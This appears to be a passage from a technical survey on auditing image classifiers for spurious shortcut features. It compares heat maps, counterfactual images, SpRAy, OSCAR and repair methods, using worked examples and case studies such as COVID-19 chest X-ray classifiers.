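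Jeyakumar and colleagues didn't test whether the training images improved anyone's understanding. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the same kind of explanation raised people's accuracy on everyday objects but lowered it on dog breeds.

People's ratings of their own understanding aren't a reliable substitute for a test either. Baer and colleagues found that these ratings were related to accuracy only when the maps were perfect. With maps that covered 55% of the right stretch, more than a third of the participants agreed that they understood the classifier, although the group's accuracy was close to chance. Kares and colleagues found no significant differences in trust or satisfaction between their three methods, even though one of them helped people more.

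Another problem with asking people whether they would use a model is that those who approve a faulty one may have noticed the fault and not minded it. In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. This makes ratings such as those in the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues harder to interpret, and it is why Sixt and colleagues asked about individual features instead.

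For counterfactual images, what people find natural may conflict with what an auditor needs. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to make their own counterfactuals for handwritten digits and doodles that a classifier had mislabelled. People made larger, meaningful changes that brought the picture closer to a typical example of the other class, whereas many programs try to make the smallest possible change. Delaney and colleagues conclude that programs should make changes like these people did, and note that researchers had tested only about 7% of counterfactual methods on users.

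A typical example of the other class is easier to recognise than a pattern of tiny changes, but it may differ from the original in too many ways. Suppose we change the toy photograph, with a = 0.6 and s = 0.9, into a typical husky on grass, with a = 0.1 and s = 0. The "wolf" logit falls to −1.4 for the first toy classifier and −1.22 for the second, so both classify the new picture as "husky". It is a valid counterfactual for both, but it can't show which classifier relies mainly on snow, because the animal and the snow changed together.

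## Choosing and combining methods in an audit

An auditor's choice of method often depends on practical matters, such as whether the classifier's gradients are available. The table compares the four main kinds of explanation.

| | Feature visualisation | Counterfactual images | Gradient heat maps | LIME-type methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Gradients | Usually gradients | Gradients | Class scores only |
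| Computation per explanation | About 256 gradient steps, or 23 to 40 seconds | Up to 375 gradient steps; from 0.02 to 50 seconds with a generator | 1 to 300 gradients | 1,000 to 8,000 runs of the classifier |
| Image generator | Optional | Usually, unless the classifier is robust | No | Optional, to fill hidden regions |
| Images containing the feature | Not needed | Not needed if the search can add the feature | Needed | Needed |
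| Scope | A class or a neuron | One photograph | One photograph | One photograph |
| Typical false alarm | Surroundings that excite the class but hardly affect real predictions | A feature the generator changed along with the one that mattered | A conspicuous object that the classifier ignores | A region that matters only because hiding it makes the image unnatural |

The computation figures come from different papers and hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The 375 steps come from Boreiko and colleagues, who allowed five attempts of 75 steps for each counterfactual.

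These computation times add up over a dataset. If a classifier processes 500 images a second, explaining 1,000 photographs takes about 33 minutes with LIME's default of 1,000 samples, and about four and a half hours with 8,000 RISE masks. SCE, at 50 seconds per counterfactual, would take almost 14 hours. The time for feature visualisation depends on the number of classes, not the number of photographs. Generating one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, at 40 seconds each, takes about 11 hours.

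### An audit step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to check a classifier that estimates a child's age group from a hand X-ray. An audit could go as follows:

1. Gather candidate features. The auditor sorts the test images by logit, looks for patterns in the mistakes and asks how the developers collected the training images. Synthesised images can suggest features that no test image contains, and it helps to use several synthesis tools, since they find different triggers. False alarms cost little at this stage.
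2. Locate each candidate. If the suspect is a hospital tag, heat maps or LIME can show whether the score lies on the tag or on something beside it.
3. Name the property that matters. The classifier might respond to the tag's text, its brightness or its position, so the auditor makes copies that differ in only one of these.
4. Intervene on that property. The auditor adds it to images that lack it, removes it from images that have it, and makes a control edit of the same size that should have no effect.
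5. Measure the effect on many images. These should not be the images that suggested the feature, because the auditor noticed it there partly by chance. It is worth recording the change in the logit as well as the answer.

The table gives invented results for 400 untagged X-rays that the classifier had placed in other age groups.

| Edit | Answers that changed to "pre-puberty" |
|---|---|
| White tag with the hospital's name | 120 |
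| White tag with scrambled letters | 116 |
| Blank white rectangle | 112 |
| Grey tag with the hospital's name | 30 |
| Patch of the same size from another X-ray | 12 |

The spurious score for the tag is 120/400, or 0.3. The tag's text hardly matters, since a blank rectangle has almost the same effect. An auditor who had tested only the original tag would probably have reported that the classifier relies on the hospital's name, and the developers might have blurred the letters without fixing the problem.

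A few images are not enough for this test. If a tag changes the answer on 5% of images, a test on ten images will show no changes about 60% of the time. With 60 images, that chance falls below 5%.

### Clustering the heat maps of a whole dataset

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups heat maps by similarity so that a person only has to look at a few from each group. Delzer and Bender describe one version:

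1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, which takes one forward and one backward pass each, and shrink the maps.
2. Give each pair of maps, h_i and h_j, the similarity s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), or 0 if they aren't near neighbours.
3. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where S holds the similarities and D holds each map's total similarity to the others. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.
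4. Use the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as short descriptions of the maps, and cluster those.

The eigenvalues also suggest how many groups there are. Suppose two maps mark a horse and two mark a tag, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83, and the large jump after the second suggests two groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier built on Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep networks. It had learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. They had already noticed the tag in individual heat maps, so the question was whether SpRAy would find it too. SpRAy sorted the horse pictures into four groups, whose maps marked:

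- a horse and rider
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- the tag in upright pictures
- the tag in wide pictures.

The tag probably formed two groups because it appears in a different place in upright and wide pictures. A spurious feature whose position varies more could be scattered over many groups.

Clark and colleagues found that a watermark can stand out in a heat map whatever the classifier has learned, so the maps alone would be weak evidence. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident in "horse" but hardly affected a deep network trained on the same photographs. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits confirm that it relied on the tag. The maps that mark hurdles only suggest that a classifier relies on the hurdles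 until someone tests this by editing them out.

SpRAy's more impressive discovery was in the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane heat maps that marked this padding. The researchers had missed the pattern when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so an intervention confirmed this fault too.

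### Strengthening a feature to identify it

Maps that mark the same region still leave the auditor to work out what in the region matters. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, used altered images for this when they created the core and spurious labels of Salient ImageNet. They ranked the neurons in the layer before the logits of their robust ResNet-50 by

importance of neuron j for class i = (average activation of j) × (weight of j in the logit of i),

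where the average covers the images that the network assigned to class i. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the logit, so it ranks above a neuron with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1.

Singla and Feizi selected the top five neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For each neuron, crowd workers saw the five photographs that activated it most, with heat maps and a *feature attack*, which alters each photograph to activate the neuron even more. In one example, the heat map covered both a cougar and wires, and the feature attack showed that the neuron was responding to the wires.

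The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious. The neurons ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so searching beyond the top five would probably have found more spurious neurons.

To extend the labels to more images, Singla and Feizi collected the 65 training photographs of each class that activated each neuron most strongly. A second group of workers compared heat maps from the top and bottom of each set. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, most workers said the maps marked the same thing, so labels based on five photographs seem to hold for all 65.

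The neurons belong to one unusual network, and other classifiers may not rely on the same features. Singla and Feizi therefore tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise to the marked regions:

x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where x is the photograph, z is random noise, m is the heat map on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ was 0.25. They chose noise over black patches, which would make the images unnatural.

The ordinary network correctly classified 95.4% of the unaltered photographs in the class "drake" (a male duck). Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for a core region, such as the bird's head. Among the 93 classes with at least one spurious neuron, Singla and Feizi found 34 in which noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core region. They found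 similar trends when they added a similar average amount of noise to each region.

This confirms that the network is sensitive to the marked regions, but not that it relies on the property the workers named. In the cougar photograph, noise on the marked region would disturb the cougar as well as the wires, so only the feature attack points to the wires. Noise could also make calm water look like gravel, and accuracy might then drop because of the gravel rather than the loss of the water. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss features without a location, such as a person's gender.

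### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

The most complete audit among these projects is by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They rebuilt classifiers of the kind several groups had published early in the pandemic. The 408 positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, while the 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single hospital in the United States. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore separated positive from negative cases perfectly. On X-rays from Spain, the classifiers lost half their predictive performance.

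To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues first computed saliency maps. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the *laterality markers*, which identify the patient's left or right side.

DeGrave and colleagues then trained GANs to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The GANs changed how opaque the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The GANs learned the differences between the two collections, whereas a counterfactual search looks for changes that would alter a particular classifier's answer. When the researchers ran their classifiers on the altered images, the answers reliably changed to the new class. However, the GANs had changed many features at once, so this didn't show which ones the classifiers relied on.

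DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the classifiers relied on two features by editing the X-rays by hand. Swapping the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray moved the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction, by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region to the top border also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the classifiers used the patient's position. The evidence about the diaphragm and the outline of the heart is weaker, because it comes from the saliency maps.

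The audit also gives a reason not to rely only on tests at other hospitals. Differences in patients' positions were similar in the American and Spanish data, so some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may have come from that shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is a reasonable inference from the loss of half the performance and the shared shortcuts, but they did not measure it directly.

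*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports heat maps that marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. The paper says only that these "possibly" represent reliance on shortcuts, and the maps can't support a stronger claim. Sicker patients are more likely to have tubes, so the obvious next test would be to edit the tubes out of their X-rays and see whether the predictions change.

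### Features that people can't see

An auditor can't easily edit a feature that nobody can see. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although clinicians generally can't point to the evidence. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed OSCAR for such cases. It compares heat maps from three networks:

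- the network under audit
- a reference network, trained for the same task on data balanced by sex
- a network trained to predict sex.

For each network, OSCAR divides every map into the same regions, ranks the regions by average score and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. It then measures how closely the audited network's ranking follows the sex network's, beyond what both share with the reference network. This is a *partial correlation*, which for ordinary correlations r between the audited network (A), the sex network (S) and the reference (R) equals

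(r_AS − r_AR·r_SR) / √((1 − r_AR²)(1 − r_SR²)).

If r_AS is 0.6 and the other two correlations are 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22. Most of the apparent agreement then comes from regions that are important to all three networks.

In one test, Achara and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair on 10,000 photographs that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. The partial correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-50, and it fell below zero as they made the training data more balanced. For a network that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, the correlation started at 0.91 and fell towards zero.

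Probes trained to recover gender from the hair networks' activations did almost equally well on the most biased network and the balanced one, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.97, although the balanced network's lowest accuracy on any group was much higher. The probes therefore could not show which network relied on gender.

Achara and colleagues describe OSCAR's evidence as correlational, but they also intervened inside the network. They weakened its features in regions that OSCAR linked to sex and strengthened them in regions linked to the task. As a control, they repeated this with shuffled maps. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of class and sex.

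| Network and images | Unchanged (%) | OSCAR's map (%) | Shuffled maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, faces | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 |

For faces, the large improvement is evidence that the shortcut lies in the regions OSCAR highlighted, but it doesn't show which property of those regions matters. For chest X-rays, the improvement was small or absent, so the map remains only a suggestion of where the shortcut lies. Achara and colleagues think one reason may be that the fluid has no fixed position, which makes it hard to choose regions to strengthen.

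OSCAR also needs images that line up with one another and a label for the suspected attribute. It can help an auditor who already suspects that sex matters, but it won't reveal sex as an attribute to test.

### Tracing a mistake to the training images

A heat map of a test image can't mark a missing feature, even when its absence causes a mistake. To address such mistakes, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, draw heat maps on the training images instead. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to training pictures of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. In one such picture, Grad-CAM marked the sheep, which didn't reveal that the missing square had caused the mistake.

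Their method scores each training image by

score = cos(g_train, g_test),

where each g is the gradient of the network's error on that image with respect to its weights. A positive score means that a small training step that reduces the error on the training image should also reduce it on the test image. The method then computes the gradient of this score with respect to the training image's pixels, usually averaged over about 50 noisy copies. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the map marked the square.

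Bacha and George tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of training and test images, using a small network. For each pair, they kept only the top-scoring 20% of the training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average and trained for one more step. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The maps therefore identify pixels that affect what the network learns. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically significant at 70%.

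Another experiment varied the share of dog training pictures with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network made more mistakes on pictures of ships with the patch, and more of the maps' highest scores fell inside the patch. This fits the claim that the maps track how much the network relies on a feature. But more of the highest scores may have fallen inside the patch partly just because more of the training images had a patch to mark.

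For one unplanted mistake, a sheep classified as "dog", the method pointed to a training picture of a dalmatian. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the network without that picture. The method also needs the training data and the network's weights, which outside auditors often don't have.

### Correcting the classifier

After developers confirm that a classifier relies on a spurious feature, they still have to fix the classifier. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to do this when data are scarce and the spurious feature almost always accompanies its class. Most of the methods need *group labels*, which record each image's class and whether the spurious feature is present.

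| Method | What it does | Group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds counterfactual images to the training data | Not needed |
| P-ClArC | Removes the feature's direction from the activations | Needed |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | Needed |
| Group DRO | Trains to reduce the error on the worst group | Needed |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on a small balanced set | Needed |

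P-ClArC shows how an explanation can become a repair. It finds a direction v in the network's activations that corresponds to the feature, as concept activation does, and replaces each image's activations a with

a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz),

where v has length 1 and z is the average for images without the feature. If a = (3, 5), v = (0, 1) and z = (2, 1), the result is (3, 1). Every image then appears to have the same, normal amount of the feature. But if v also carries some real evidence about the class, the repair removes that too. It also applies to all classes, although a feature that is spurious for one class may be meaningful for another.

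The three explanation-based methods (CFKD and the two versions of ClArC) generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by other researchers would be valuable.

Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender tested the methods that need them with both the true labels and labels derived from SpRAy's clusters. In an easy case, where half the pictures of the digit 0 were red, SpRAy separated the pictures that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. It worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small, which are also the cases where a person would find it hardest to label the groups by hand.

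Small groups also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If the validation set contains only ten untagged X-rays from the "pre-puberty" group, one more correct answer raises the accuracy on them by ten percentage points. Developers could choose the wrong method or setting because of a single image. They can compare the classifier before and after the repair on many more images by pasting tags onto untagged X-rays and removing tags from tagged ones.
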